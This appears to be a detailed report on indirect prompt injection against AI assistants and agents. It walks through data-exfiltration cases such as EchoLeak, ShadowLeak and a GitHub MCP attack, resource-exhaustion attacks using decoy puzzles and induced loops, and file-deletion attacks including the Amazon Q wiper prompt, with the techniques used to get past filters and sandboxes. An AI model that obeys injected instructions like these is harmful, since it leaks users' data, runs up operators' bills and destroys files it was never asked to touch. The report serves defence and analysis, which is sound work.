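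The attack finally worked when the injected instructions told the model to encode the data in Base64, on the pretext that this kept it secure. Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests but doesn't say how many it ran. According to Radware, the encoding worked because the software carrying out the request received only a harmless-looking string. That is plausible, but Radware was inferring the behaviour of OpenAI's internal checks from outside. The encoding may also have made the model more likely to comply with the request.

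In EchoLeak, the request for the image came from the employee's browser, so the employer's network could in principle have recorded or blocked it. In ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's servers and never crossed the employer's network, so only OpenAI could have stopped it. OpenAI had a check, called url_safe, that limited the addresses from which ChatGPT's interface would load images, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could open.

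Other assistants have had the same weakness. *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, by the security firm PromptArmor, shows an attacker's server log containing tickets and documents from a company's Atlassian account. Rovo, Atlassian's agent, sent them without a click from the user, despite a setting that lets an organisation control web search. An administrator who had used that setting could reasonably have thought that data could not leave this way.

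In August 2026 a researcher at the security company Adversa showed that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, could leak users' chats and personal information when asked to summarise a web page. The page contained encrypted instructions and the means to decrypt them, so a filter that only scanned the incoming text did not flag them. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) notes that Musk's company had known about the flaw since June and that Grok was still leaking data at the time of the report.

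### Messages and public posts

An agent that can send email or post to a website already has a way to send data out, often in large amounts. The attacker can collect that data without a server. An ordinary account on a service the agent uses may be enough, and if the agent posts in public, the attacker can just read the post.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack of this sort on GitHub, where programmers store and share code in public or private repositories. The agent was Claude Desktop running Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, connected to GitHub through GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, so the researchers filed one containing instructions. When the user asked the agent to look at the repository's open issues, it read the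 planted issue, opened the user's private repositories and copied information from them into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

The victim was a demonstration account that Invariant Labs set up. The attack also depends on how the user handles confirmations. By default, Claude Desktop asks before each tool call, and a careful user might wonder why a question about a public game required opening private files. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The user doesn't have to click anything the attacker made, but must have given up this default check.

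Every request in this attack went to GitHub, which the agent needed for its job, so a list of permitted domains would have allowed them all. GitHub's software also worked as designed. The user had permission to read the private repositories and write to the public one, and the fault was in letting a stranger's text direct the agent to copy data from the former to the latter. For that reason, Invariant Labs argues that GitHub can't fix the problem alone by patching its server.

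### Shells, sandboxes and generated files

A shell is probably the hardest route to block. The standard programs for downloading files can usually upload them too, and one short command can send a whole folder. The model doesn't have to write out the contents, so the 44-minute estimate for a megabyte no longer applies. Blocking web traffic may not be enough, because a computer looks up a server's name before contacting it. A query about a name in the attacker's domain normally reaches a machine the attacker controls, and the name itself can carry a few dozen bytes of data.

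Developers therefore often run a model's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with little or no network access. One of the three ReLeak attacks against Microsoft 365 Copilot escaped such a sandbox. Simonovich (2026) disclosed the attacks in *ReLeak* on 3 December 2026 for Cato Networks, which had bought Aim Security the year before. All three begin much as EchoLeak did, when the victim receives an email, never opens it, and later asks Copilot an ordinary question. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes how each attack gets the data out.

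In the sandbox attack, Copilot ran Python code that was supposed to have no network access. The researchers bypassed the restriction, and the code sent data directly to an outside server. Microsoft rated this flaw critical. Another attack used an image address and relayed the data through Bing. In the remaining attack, Copilot created an Office document or PDF containing a link with the stolen data in its address. The user didn't have to open the file, because Microsoft's background processing later accessed it and sent the data out.

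The generated-file attack shows why outbound channels are hard to list. Neither the tool that writes a document nor the service that processes it looks like a way to contact outsiders, so a developer who reviewed each separately might well approve both.

### Were any of these real thefts?

Security researchers demonstrated all of these attacks, and nobody has publicly tied any of them to a real theft. Microsoft confirmed to Aim Labs that EchoLeak had affected no customers, and Cato knows of none affected by ReLeak. Grafana Labs has no evidence that anyone used GrafanaGhost. Attempts at theft are also rare among the injected instructions found on public web pages.

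These statements are some evidence, because the companies can search their own records, but they are weaker evidence where a theft would leave few traces. In ShadowLeak, the victim's employer would have had no record of the theft to examine, and even the company that holds the logs could easily miss a Base64 string in one web request among millions. Grafana Labs' statement that no data leaked also covers only its hosted service, Grafana Cloud.

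| Attack | Reported or disclosed | Fixed | What the user had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Reported January 2025 | May 2025 | Ask Copilot a work question |
| GitHub agent | Disclosed 26 May 2025 | No single patch | Ask about open issues and let the tool calls run |
| ShadowLeak | Reported 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | Ask for research on the mailbox |
| GrafanaGhost | Disclosed April 2026 | Before disclosure | Disputed |
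| ReLeak | Reported 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September to 15 November 2026 | Ask Copilot a work question |

The EchoLeak dates, including Aim Labs' publication on 11 June 2025, come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, and at least 87 days from Cato's report to fix the Bing flaw in ReLeak. Ravia knew of no setting or habit that would have protected customers from EchoLeak before the fix.

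Researchers call most of these attacks "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to click on anything from the attacker. In each case someone still had to use the assistant, but that is hardly an obstacle when people use it many times a day.

Noma and Grafana Labs disagree about how much the user had to do for GrafanaGhost to work. Noma says the theft needed no user interaction and ran in the background. Joe McManus, Grafana Labs' chief information security officer, told CyberScoop that the user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow the instructions in the logs, even after the assistant had flagged them as malicious. The two companies may be describing different parts of the attack, since loading the image needs no click and McManus's objection concerns what has to happen before that. If McManus is right, GrafanaGhost exploited a real flaw in an address check but was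 a much less practical attack than EchoLeak.

### How well the controls have worked

The simplest control is not to load outside images. An interface that shows only images from its own storage would have blocked the image attacks described above, provided that the storage service doesn't fetch outside addresses itself. The assistant then can't show pictures from the web, but that seems a small loss for a tool that mostly handles office documents.

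How well the rule works depends heavily on how the developer enforces it. Copilot searched the text of the reply for outside links and images, but missed one way of writing them. Grafana's check examined the address, but interpreted it differently from the browser. In both cases, the check approved a request without correctly identifying what the browser would do. A control that acts when the browser is about to contact a server avoids this problem because it relies on the browser's own interpretation. Microsoft's Content-Security-Policy worked this way. It stopped the browser from contacting Aim Labs' server directly, and was the safeguard that took the researchers the most effort to get around.

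It failed because the list of permitted places was too generous. The list had 29 distinct entries, many of them wildcards covering every server under a domain. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each entry has a 2% chance of including some service that will pass a request on to an outsider. The chance that at least one does is then

1 − 0.98²⁹ ≈ 44%

A list of three entries would reduce that to about 6%. A large company is likely to have several services that fetch outside pages for legitimate purposes, such as showing link previews. Microsoft fixed the Teams route in 2025, but two separate disclosures in 2026 described attacks that used Bing as a relay. Maintainers of an allow-list need to ask what each permitted service can be made to do, as well as who owns it.

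Allow-lists are less practical for an agent's own requests, because a research agent needs to open more than a few approved sites. A developer could instead let the agent open only the exact addresses that appear in the user's message or in search results. The model then couldn't add a stolen key to an address. An attacker who got 1,000 prepared pages into the search results could still work out a login code from which pages the agent opened, but this would take much more work than ShadowLeak did. A limit on the number of requests would help here too, since stealing a 40-character key this way would take 24 requests.

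Requiring a click or an approval makes theft less likely but doesn't prevent it. SearchLeak needed only one click. An approval prompt could show the full URL, but few people would recognise their home address in it if it were encoded in Base64. Confirmation is more useful for actions that are easy to understand, such as sending an email to an unfamiliar recipient or publishing a post that mentions a salary, but it only helps if the user hasn't turned it off.

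Some defenders search the outgoing data for secrets. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) added a scanner to its MCP server that inspects the data in an agent's tool calls to and from public repositories and blocks credentials such as access tokens. Scanning suits API keys, which often follow a fixed pattern that software can recognise. It would probably not have caught the salary and the plan to emigrate that Invariant Labs took in its attack, because they look like any other text. Encoding the data may also defeat this kind of scanner, unless the scanner decodes it.

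Keeping secrets from the model is more dependable. If the software that makes a tool call adds the API key itself, the key never enters the context window, and no wording can get the model to reveal it. This doesn't help with the contents of a mailbox, which the assistant has to read to be useful. It also isn't enough if the agent can run shell commands on a machine that stores the key in a file.

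Invariant Labs proposed letting an agent work with only one repository per session, a rule that doesn't depend on recognising secrets. Software compares the repository named in each tool call with those named earlier and blocks the call if they differ. This would have stopped the demonstrated attack without relying on the model's judgement, because an agent that had read the planted issue in the public repository could not then have opened the private ones. The rule is a simple case of information-flow control, which restricts where data may go according to where it came from. It is crude, since programmers sometimes need an agent to work across repositories, and it doesn't cover other tools, so an agent working in a private repository could still email the code to someone. Invariant Labs was also promoting its own product for enforcing such rules.

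Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the Copilot attack, recommends combining several defences, including improving filters, isolating prompts by source and sandboxing the model's output. Layered defences make an attack more laborious, as Radware's failed attempts show, but the EchoLeak attack got through four layers. The layers are also less independent than they look if one team of researchers can test each in turn until they find a way past it.

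Fixing one exit at a time has not kept up with new features. Researchers disclosed four leaks in Copilot in 18 months: EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ReLeak and CoSnitch. The security company Varonis found CoSnitch, and Microsoft had patched it by the time TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covered it in August 2026. Many researchers study Copilot, so the count doesn't show that it is worse than its competitors. Two of the three exits in ReLeak were abilities to run code and create files, so developers who add such features would do well to test them as outbound channels before release.

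## How does an injected instruction overload a system?

An injected instruction overloads a system by making it do far more work than the user's request needs. The extra work may be text the model writes, steps an agent takes or programs that run on the host computer. Controls on outbound data do little to prevent this. OWASP includes this weakness in its list of common risks as "unbounded consumption". Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, cite it as a route to denial of service, in which a service becomes too slow or busy for its ordinary users.

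### What a request costs

Companies that sell access to a model usually charge by the token, and they charge more for output than for input. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) lists a price of $10 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5. Output also takes longer, because a model can process its input largely in parallel but has to produce its reply one token at a time.

A chatbot that answers one question processes its input once. An agent processes most of its input again at every step, because the model keeps nothing between calls and the software resends the whole history each time. Suppose the context starts at c tokens and each step adds d more. The model processes c tokens at step 1, c + d at step 2, and c + (n−1)d at step n. Over n steps, that comes to

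total input = nc + dn(n−1)/2

With c = 5,000 and d = 2,000, a five-step task uses 45,000 input tokens and a 50-step task uses 2.7 million. Ten times as many steps need 60 times as much input because the second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. At an illustrative $2 per million input tokens, the cost rises from 9 cents to $5.40.

Many providers reduce this cost by caching. They store the work already done on the unchanged part of the input and charge less to reuse it. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the 50-step task costs about 73 cents, 22 times as much as the five-step one. The victim pays much less with caching, but the cost still grows faster than the number of steps.

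In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) derived the same formula and tested it on an agent running GPT-5.5. The agent had to search a three-page document, and the researchers added 400 tokens of padding to the search tool's results. When only the first result had padding, each of the next three model calls had 404 to 407 extra input tokens. When every result had padding, the excess grew from 404 to 812 to 1,214. The test was very small, with only one usable session for the growing case, but the numbers closely match the formula.

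### Very long output

The simplest overload payload is a request for an enormous reply. Unit 42 found text on a personal website telling an AI to print the word "cabbage" five million times. If each word took one token, a model producing 100 tokens a second would need almost 14 hours to finish, and the reply would cost $50 at GPT-5's output price.

The reply would end much sooner than that, because developers set a maximum length. Zhou and colleagues used a maximum of 16,384 tokens in their experiments. A reply of that length would take less than three minutes to write and cost about 16 cents. The model might also refuse, or print a few cabbages and stop. Unit 42 classes the example as minor resource exhaustion, which seems right for a single reader. If an automated system read the page 10,000 times and produced the longest permitted reply each time, the bill would be about $1,600. But the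 operator would probably block the page long before then, because a reply full of cabbages is easy to notice.

### Hidden reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. Providers generally charge for this text as output, although they often hide it from the user. Kumar and colleagues planted decoy problems in material that a model would retrieve. When a user asks an ordinary question, the software fetches a web page containing the decoy, and the model solves it in its hidden reasoning before answering. The answer looks normal but takes longer and costs more.

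A Sudoku puzzle can be a better decoy than a problem that people find harder. Three models used an average of about 21,000 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku puzzle, compared with 8,900 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suspect that puzzles with many small, checkable steps produce the most reasoning because the model keeps finding errors and going back. For most of their tests they used Markov decision processes, which are problems about calculating the long-run value of a series of choices. They had a language model write new versions of a problem and kept the ones that produced the most reasoning.

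Telling the model to solve a puzzle the user hadn't asked about and hide the result tended to fail. The injected text therefore made a trivial detail of the model's answer, such as whether to include the word "true", depend on the solution. The decoy puzzle is the payload, and the pretext for solving it is the override wording.

In the largest test, Kumar and colleagues tried a general-purpose decoy on nine models. OpenAI's o1 went from 570 to 7,150 reasoning tokens on FreshQA, a set of factual questions, and from 160 to 7,440 on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The decoy added roughly 7,000 tokens in both cases, but the increase was 46-fold on SQuAD and 13-fold on FreshQA, mainly because the SQuAD questions needed less reasoning without the decoy. On MuSR, a set of long, multi-step reasoning puzzles, the largest increase was 12-fold. Accuracy rose in some tests and fell in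 others, mostly by less than ten percentage points.

The paper calls the method a slowdown attack, but these results are in tokens rather than seconds. At 100 tokens a second, 7,000 extra tokens would delay an answer by 70 seconds. On FreshQA, the attack raised GPT-5's reasoning tokens from 560 to 3,610, which adds about 3 cents per question at its output price. Over a million questions that would be roughly $30,000, so the attack matters most if the poisoned page is popular.

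A decoy written to fit a particular page can increase a model's reasoning even more. The best one increased GPT-5's reasoning to 15,500 tokens, about 28 times the normal amount. An attacker can also develop a decoy without access to the target model. Decoys tuned on o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning by 12 times, slightly more than decoys tuned on DeepSeek-R1 itself.

Newer models don't seem more resistant. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-5 each used about 560 reasoning tokens on the unmodified FreshQA questions, but the decoy raised this to 2,180 for o3-mini and 3,610 for GPT-5. Among Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 used 1,710 tokens under attack and Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900.

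Kumar and colleagues also planted decoys in code, in the README files that describe software projects, and in skill files, which give an agent instructions for a type of task. Reasoning rose by up to 12.7 times in OpenCode running the Kimi K2.6 model, 4.3 times in OpenAI's Codex and 2.8 times in Anthropic's Claude Code. For Codex, the extra visible output added more to the bill than the extra reasoning did. The poisoned skill file added about 600 reasoning tokens but more than 7,000 output tokens, because the agent wrote extra files to solve the decoy. The finished programs still passed all their tests, so a developer who checked only the result would not have noticed a problem.

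*CODE* (2026) describes an attack that lengthens reasoning without a puzzle. It plants contradictions in the documents a model retrieves, so that the model spends longer trying to reconcile them.

### Repeated tool calls

A single reply can't exceed the maximum length, but an agent can keep making calls. If each reply can have up to M tokens and the agent makes n calls, the limit on total output rises to nM tokens, as Zhou and colleagues point out. The growing history also adds input tokens to process.

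In *Breaking Agents*, an early study of induced loops, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) added text telling an agent to repeat its previous action many times. They counted the attack as successful if the agent failed to finish its task. In 144 simulated cases, agents using GPT-3.5 Turbo failed 15.3% of the time without the attack and 59.4% with it. The failure rate under attack was 32.1% for GPT-4 and 88.1% for Claude 2.

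Those figures are for text attached to the user's own request, which the model would normally follow. The attack was much weaker when the text came from outside. With a working Gmail agent, it caused loops in 90% of cases through the user's request but in 20% through an incoming email. With an agent that analysed data files, the rates were 85% through the request and zero through a file. The study is therefore stronger evidence that these old models could get stuck in loops than that an outsider could easily cause this.

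A blunt order to repeat an action is also easy to recognise. In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried a subtler attack, in which they tried to convince an agent that it hadn't finished. Most agents decide for themselves when to stop, based on what is in their context window, which may include text from strangers. The injected text might give a false estimate of how much of the work is complete, add another phase to the task, or praise the agent's progress and encourage it to keep exploring.

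Xu and colleagues tested ten such strategies on eight models, using 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several tools. On average, agents took 2.33 times as many steps as normal. An automated attacker that probed each model's weaknesses and wrote text to exploit them raised the average to 3.57 times, with a maximum of 25. Praise was the most effective of the hand-written strategies. Tasks with a clear finishing point were harder to prolong. For example, false claims of authority multiplied the steps by 3.58 on technology questions but only 1.68 on mathematics, where an agent can check its answer.

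The tools in this experiment were simulated, so the results are less certain to hold for real agents. Total token use rose by 3.93 times under the automated attack, hardly more than the number of steps did. In the example agent above, the same increase in steps would multiply the input tokens by more than eight. The history in these tasks probably grew slowly compared with the starting context, and longer tasks with bulky tool results could use far more tokens.

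An attacker who controls a tool can do more than one who controls a web page. Zhou and colleagues modified the text that tool servers sent to an agent. Before returning the real result, each server required the agent to make a series of numbered calls, each containing a long, useless list. The researchers tested six models on 464 queries from two collections of tool-use tasks. On one collection, Mistral Large's average output rose from 87 tokens per query to 57,255, a factor of 658. The smallest increase was by a factor of about 65. The agents still completed most tasks correctly.

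A similar attack can come in an add-on. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a malicious skill for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Zhang, Xia and colleagues report a resulting six- to sevenfold increase in token use, and about a ninefold increase in one kind of failure. This is much less than Zhou and colleagues found, but the test used a realistic installation and a live model service.

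The newest of these studies, *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, November 2026), describes an attacker who pays a business software company a flat subscription for an agent. The attacker submits a tool that reports whether a background process, such as updating the staff directory, has finished. The attacker then gives the agent an ordinary task and asks it to confirm that the process is complete before stopping. On a busy system, new updates keep arriving, so the tool truthfully reports that the process is still running and the agent keeps checking.

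When asked to create a chat channel and post a message, the agent using the Qwen3.8-27B model made 200 tool calls under attack instead of five. Control tests on the same kind of task showed that the attack needed both the extra request and the ongoing updates. The agent never used the new tool without the request, and it checked once and stopped without the updates. On a command-line task, three of the four main models tested ran for 1,200 seconds under attack, compared with roughly 20 to 30 seconds normally.

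These figures depend heavily on the limits the researchers set. The 200 calls and the 1,200 seconds were both maximums. When the limit was 40 turns, the same model made 40 calls, which was ten times the normal number rather than 40 times. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 did stop by itself on the channel task, after 26 calls. Yu and colleagues also chose their tasks selectively. Their attacker writes both the request and the tool, so this isn't indirect prompt injection. But an injected instruction to wait for a process that never finishes might have the same effect on an agent that already has a status tool.

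### Agents that trigger one another

A loop can also run between agents. Zhang, Tan and colleagues controlled one agent and used its messages to disrupt others. The loop attack succeeded in 30% of cases among Gmail agents and in 80% when a data-analysis agent passed its results to a Gmail agent.

Whether such an attack dies out or spreads depends on how many new agents each affected agent triggers. Suppose, for illustration, that an affected agent writes to ten others and each has a 30% chance of following the instruction and writing to ten more. Each generation is then three times the size of the last, and five generations after the first agent the total is

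1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 agents

With a 5% chance, each generation would be half the size of the last and the attack would soon die out. But even two agents can keep each other busy indefinitely if each answers every message from the other.

A step limit on each agent does little to stop messages from multiplying, since an agent may need only three or four steps to read a message and send replies. Developers can instead attach a counter to each message and discard the message after a fixed number of hops, as computer networks have long done with packets. They could also set a single limit on all the work that follows from one request, however many agents take part.

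### Pages that never finish loading

Google searched an archive of public web pages for injected instructions and found one meant to send AI readers to a separate page. That page streams text without end, so it never finishes loading. Google thinks the author may have wanted to waste resources or cause timeouts, and classifies it as an attempt to deter AI agents. Google gives no evidence that any system got stuck.

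The software that fetches a page normally waits for the server to signal the end of the page. If the signal never comes, the software holds the connection open and may keep storing text until it runs out of memory. The model doesn't process any tokens while it waits for the page, so a token budget doesn't help at this stage. If the software stops waiting and passes on what it has received, that text can also fill the model's context window.

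A poorly designed timeout may not help. Many programs stop waiting only after the server has sent nothing for a set period, such as 30 seconds, so a server that sends one character every 20 seconds would never trigger the limit. The software needs a limit on the total time and another on the size of the page. Both are easy to add, and they protect against hostile websites as well as broken ones and overlong pages that can cause failures by accident.

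### Commands that exhaust the host computer

If an agent can run shell commands, the attacker can overload the computer directly. Unit 42 found a page that included a fork bomb, a very short program that starts copies of itself, each of which starts more. If the number doubles each round, there are more than 32,000 copies after 15 rounds. The computer soon has no processor time or room for anything else, and may become so unresponsive that the owner has to restart it. The page also contained a command to delete files.

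Unit 42 rates this page as critical based on what its author intended, not on any damage it observed. The difference in rating from the cabbage example is still reasonable, because the model has to write only a few tokens to start a fork bomb, which then runs outside the model. Limits on the model's output therefore don't prevent the overload.

For decades, operating systems have let administrators limit how many processes an account may start and how much memory, disk space and processor time it may use. An agent running in a sandbox with such limits can crash its own sandbox but not the rest of the machine. The operating system that Alhindi describes applies the same principle by giving each agent a fixed share of processor time.

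Agents can also use up a computer's resources through ordinary programming faults, such as opening files or starting processes and never closing them. Zhang, Xia and colleagues cite a testing tool, AgentDoS, that found 36 resource-exhaustion flaws in 16 of 20 open-source agents. An attacker can use such flaws to overload the computer even when the agent has no general-purpose shell.

### A raised bill or a failed service

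The same extra work can lead to a large bill or an outage, depending on how the operator pays for computing. If the operator rents capacity that expands with demand, the service may continue normally while the bill rises, which researchers call "denial of wallet". If the operator has a fixed number of machines, the bill stays the same but other users have to wait.

To measure the effect on other users, Zhou and colleagues ran ordinary requests alongside their attack on a server with eight graphics processors. Those requests ran at about half their normal speed. Long agent runs filled much of the memory that a model server uses to keep track of text in progress, raising peak use from under 1% in typical cases to between 35% and 74%. The server was handling 25 queries at a time, so slowing a large commercial service as much would presumably take far more attack traffic.

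Zhang, Xia and colleagues calculated the cost of 69 sessions with hostile tool results. The most expensive cost $3.40, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive of nine normal sessions. They also report that total input reached 14,293 times the size of the first model call. This ratio exaggerates the harm because it is high for any long task. In the 50-step example above, it would be 540 without an attack. The dollar figures are a better guide to harm, although the comparison is imperfect because the normal sessions used a different task.

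The person who receives the attack may not be the one who pays for the extra reasoning. A chatbot subscriber usually pays a fixed monthly fee, so the company that runs the chatbot absorbs the cost. The subscriber may notice only a slow answer, or may run out of their allowance earlier than usual. A developer who pays by the token is billed for the extra reasoning.

In NIST's terms, a higher bill isn't a loss of availability, because the service still works. It leads to one if the operator runs out of money or switches the service off to stop the spending. A spending limit switches it off automatically. Zhang, Xia and colleagues observe that an attack can interrupt the task if the system has a budget, or keep running up costs if it doesn't.

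### How well limits work

Developers have several kinds of limit to choose from, and each leaves a gap.

| Limit | What it restrains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per reply | Repeated words, long reasoning | Many separate replies |
| Steps or tool calls per task | Loops by one agent | Expensive single steps, chains of agents |
| Total time | Endless pages, stuck programs | Costly work that finishes quickly |
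| Spending | The total bill | Service lost when the money runs out |
| Processes, memory and disk space | Damage to the host computer | The cost of model calls |

A limit on each reply is not enough for an agent, because it can make many calls. With a maximum of 16,384 tokens per reply and 200 calls, an agent could still write almost 3.3 million tokens, which would cost about $33 at GPT-5's price. Lowering the limit on steps reduces input more than proportionally, because input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. In the example agent, reducing the limit from 50 steps to 25 cuts the worst-case input by 73%, from 2.7 million tokens to 725,000.

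However, Zhou and colleagues found that their attack still succeeded with most models under caps on tokens and tool calls, by using as much of the allowance as it could. The caps did reduce the resources each successful attack used. This may be good enough for an operator, since 20 wasted steps are usually only a nuisance.

Detecting the attack from its wording has worked badly. The safety filters Kumar and colleagues tried didn't flag their decoys, and five commercial or open-source scanners flagged none of Yu and colleagues' 22 tools. In the 2024 study, models asked whether an instruction was harmful recognised every attempt to steal data but none of the loop attacks. This is understandable, because solving a puzzle or checking a status again is harmless by itself.

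Removing irrelevant material before the model sees it can reduce accuracy. When Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter poisoned documents, this prevented much of the extra reasoning caused by decoys written to fit their page, but accuracy fell by about half because the filter also removed useful information. Rewording the documents worked better against general-purpose decoys, bringing reasoning below its normal level, but decoys written to fit the page still increased it by 1.5 times. Another option is to base the amount of reasoning allowed on the user's question alone, so that a puzzle in a web page can't increase it.

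The main drawback of limits is that they also stop legitimate work. Suppose a company's agent handles 1,000 tasks a day, of which 20 legitimately need 50 steps and one is an attack that would also run for 50. A limit of 25 steps saves almost 2 million input tokens on the attack, but it also cuts off the 20 long tasks halfway, after they have used 14.5 million tokens in total and produced nothing. The company would be better off letting the attack run, though the limit would be worth having if there were 500 attacks a day.

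An attacker can also use up a shared budget and shut out everyone else. At $5.40 per attack, 19 attacks exhaust a daily budget of $100. Separate allowances for each user or task contain the damage, but an operator still needs an overall limit in case an attack reaches many users at once. An alert set well below that limit gives someone time to find the cause.

A more flexible approach is to start with a small allowance and extend it when the agent makes progress. Ordinary software should check for that progress, for example by confirming that a test now passes or that a database has a new record. The model's own assessment isn't reliable, because the attacks in *LoopTrap* work by distorting it. This approach suits programming better than open-ended research, where progress is hard to check automatically.

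Developers can also make long tasks cheaper by shortening the history an agent keeps. Zhang, Xia and colleagues compared agents that kept every tool result in full, kept short summaries, or deleted old results. On one class of tasks, keeping everything cost 21% to 30% more than summarising. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents that kept summaries succeeded in 10 or 11 of 12 cases, depending on the provider, but agents that deleted old results succeeded in only 2.

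The same researchers combined limits on input size, input growth, repeated calls and spending. The combination stopped all 41 recorded attacks in replays, though replays can't show how an attacker would adapt. In a live test, it blocked all ten attack-like sessions and let all 20 normal tasks finish. The normal tasks had only four steps, so they are poor evidence about whether such limits would interrupt long ones.

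Few developers seem to include these protections in tool servers. Zhang, Xia and colleagues examined the code of 95 randomly chosen public projects for MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools, and found a relevant safeguard in 17. Only one of those limited cost. Application developers therefore shouldn't assume that the server will enforce a budget. Most agents may still have limits, because the application that calls the model is a better place to set them.

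An agent that reaches a limit halfway through updating 1,000 customer records may leave some in the new format and some in the old, which can be worse than not starting. The software should save the agent's progress so that a person can inspect it and let the task continue. If changes have to happen together, the software can hold them back until the whole task is complete.

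## How does an injected instruction delete files or destroy data?

An injected instruction destroys data by getting an agent to call a delete or overwrite function that its account already has permission to use. One short command can remove a whole folder, so limits on tokens, steps and spending do little to prevent deletion. How much is lost depends mainly on what the account can change and whether a copy survives somewhere the agent can't alter.

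### Routes from text to deletion

An injected instruction can delete files most directly through an agent with shell access. Every common operating system includes a program that deletes files, usually without moving them to the Trash or Recycle Bin. The agent can also write and run a script that deletes files, so a filter that looks only for the usual deletion program may miss it.

A file-management tool gives the developer more control. The model requests a specific operation, such as deleting one file, and ordinary software carries it out. That software can refuse requests that affect files outside a chosen folder. Even without a delete operation, an agent can destroy data if it can overwrite files.

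An agent deletes data from a database by sending it a query. The query normally includes a condition that selects which records to delete, and without one it deletes every record in the table. Other queries remove whole tables. Many databases let a program group queries into a transaction, which it can undo until it commits the changes (makes them permanent). This protects the data only if something other than the agent checks the result before the commit.

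Cloud and office services have their own delete functions, which programs call over the internet using an access token. One call might delete a document, a server, a disk or a user's account.

| Route | What it can destroy | Usual way to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Shell command | Any file the account can change | Backup or version history |
| File-management tool | Files in the permitted folders | The tool's own undo, if it has one, or a backup |
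| Database query | Any table the database account can change | Undo before the commit, or a backup |
| Service's delete function | Anything the token covers | Trash or delayed deletion, if the service offers it |

### What decides the extent of the loss

The permanent loss can be written in terms of three sets. Let R be the data that the deletion targets, W the data that the account can change, and C the data with an intact copy out of the agent's reach. Then

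permanent loss = (R ∩ W) \ C

where ∩ means "in both sets" and \ means "except". In an accident, R depends on the mistake and may be small. An attacker can choose R and may simply ask for everything, which leaves the owner in control of only W and C.

An agent's working directory, the folder it starts in, determines how the computer interprets incomplete paths but does not limit W. An agent that starts in a project folder can still delete files elsewhere by giving a full path. Willison (2025) quoted Claude's diagnosis of a command that had deleted most of a user's Mac. According to that diagnosis, Claude Code's command to delete three project folders had accidentally included the user's home directory, where people keep most of their own files. A sandbox or a restricted account would prevent the agent from deleting files outside its working directory.

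If an agent runs a command without asking, the user may have no chance to stop a deletion. Many coding agents ask before they run a command but make exceptions for programs that seem harmless. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a notice about two of Amazon's coding tools, acknowledged that an injection could exploit such exceptions. The tools could run certain file-search and text-printing programs without asking. One of the search programs can also delete the files it finds, so a list of safe programs has to account for how the agent uses each one. The attack required the agent to access a malicious file during an open chat session.

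### The Amazon Q incident

In July 2025 an attacker got a deletion prompt into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, the Amazon Q Developer extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, develops the extension in a public GitHub repository.

Anyone can submit a pull request to such a repository. AWS's build service automatically built some of these proposed changes, which meant running strangers' code. A notice from AWS (2025) explains that the attacker used a build to read the repository's access token from memory. Wiz's *CodeBreach*, a later study of the build service, identifies the same mechanism. The token had broader permissions than it needed, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), so the attacker could use it to add code directly to the repository.

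The attacker gave a simpler account, claiming that AWS had handed over administrator credentials "on a silver platter" after a pull request, as SC Media reports in *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025). For *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*, Zenity Labs searched GitHub's public records for a pull request that the attacker supposedly made in late June, but found none from the account involved.

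Zenity Labs worked out the next steps from the same records. On the evening of 13 July, the attacker saved the prompt in a file that looked like a backup. Twenty minutes later, the attacker changed the extension's packaging script to fetch this file and use it in place of one of the extension's own. The script did this only for release builds, which kept the malicious code out of test builds. AWS released the result as version 1.84.0 on 17 July.

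The added code was meant to run Amazon Q's command-line agent with every tool approved in advance and without asking the user any questions. According to PromptRiskDB's *Code to Deploy Destructive AI Agent Discovered in Amazon Q*, a copy of a record from a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the prompt told the agent to return the computer nearly to its factory state, starting with the user's home directory but skipping hidden folders. The agent was also to find any AWS accounts set up on the computer and use them to shut down servers, delete stored files and remove users. It was to log its deletions and keep working until it finished.

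PromptRiskDB classifies this as direct prompt injection. The extension would have given the prompt to the agent, so the attacker didn't need override wording to make fetched text look like a user's request. The attacker didn't need a language model either, because someone who can change an extension's code can add an ordinary program that deletes files, which would work more predictably. But a prompt lets the agent adapt to each computer, for example by finding out which cloud accounts it has.

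Nobody has published the number of people who received version 1.84.0, which was current for about 31 hours. SC Media reports more than 964,000 installations, but that total covers all versions since the extension first appeared in Microsoft's marketplace, so it is a poor guide to how many people installed or updated to this one. AWS removed the malicious code and released version 1.85.0 on 19 July.

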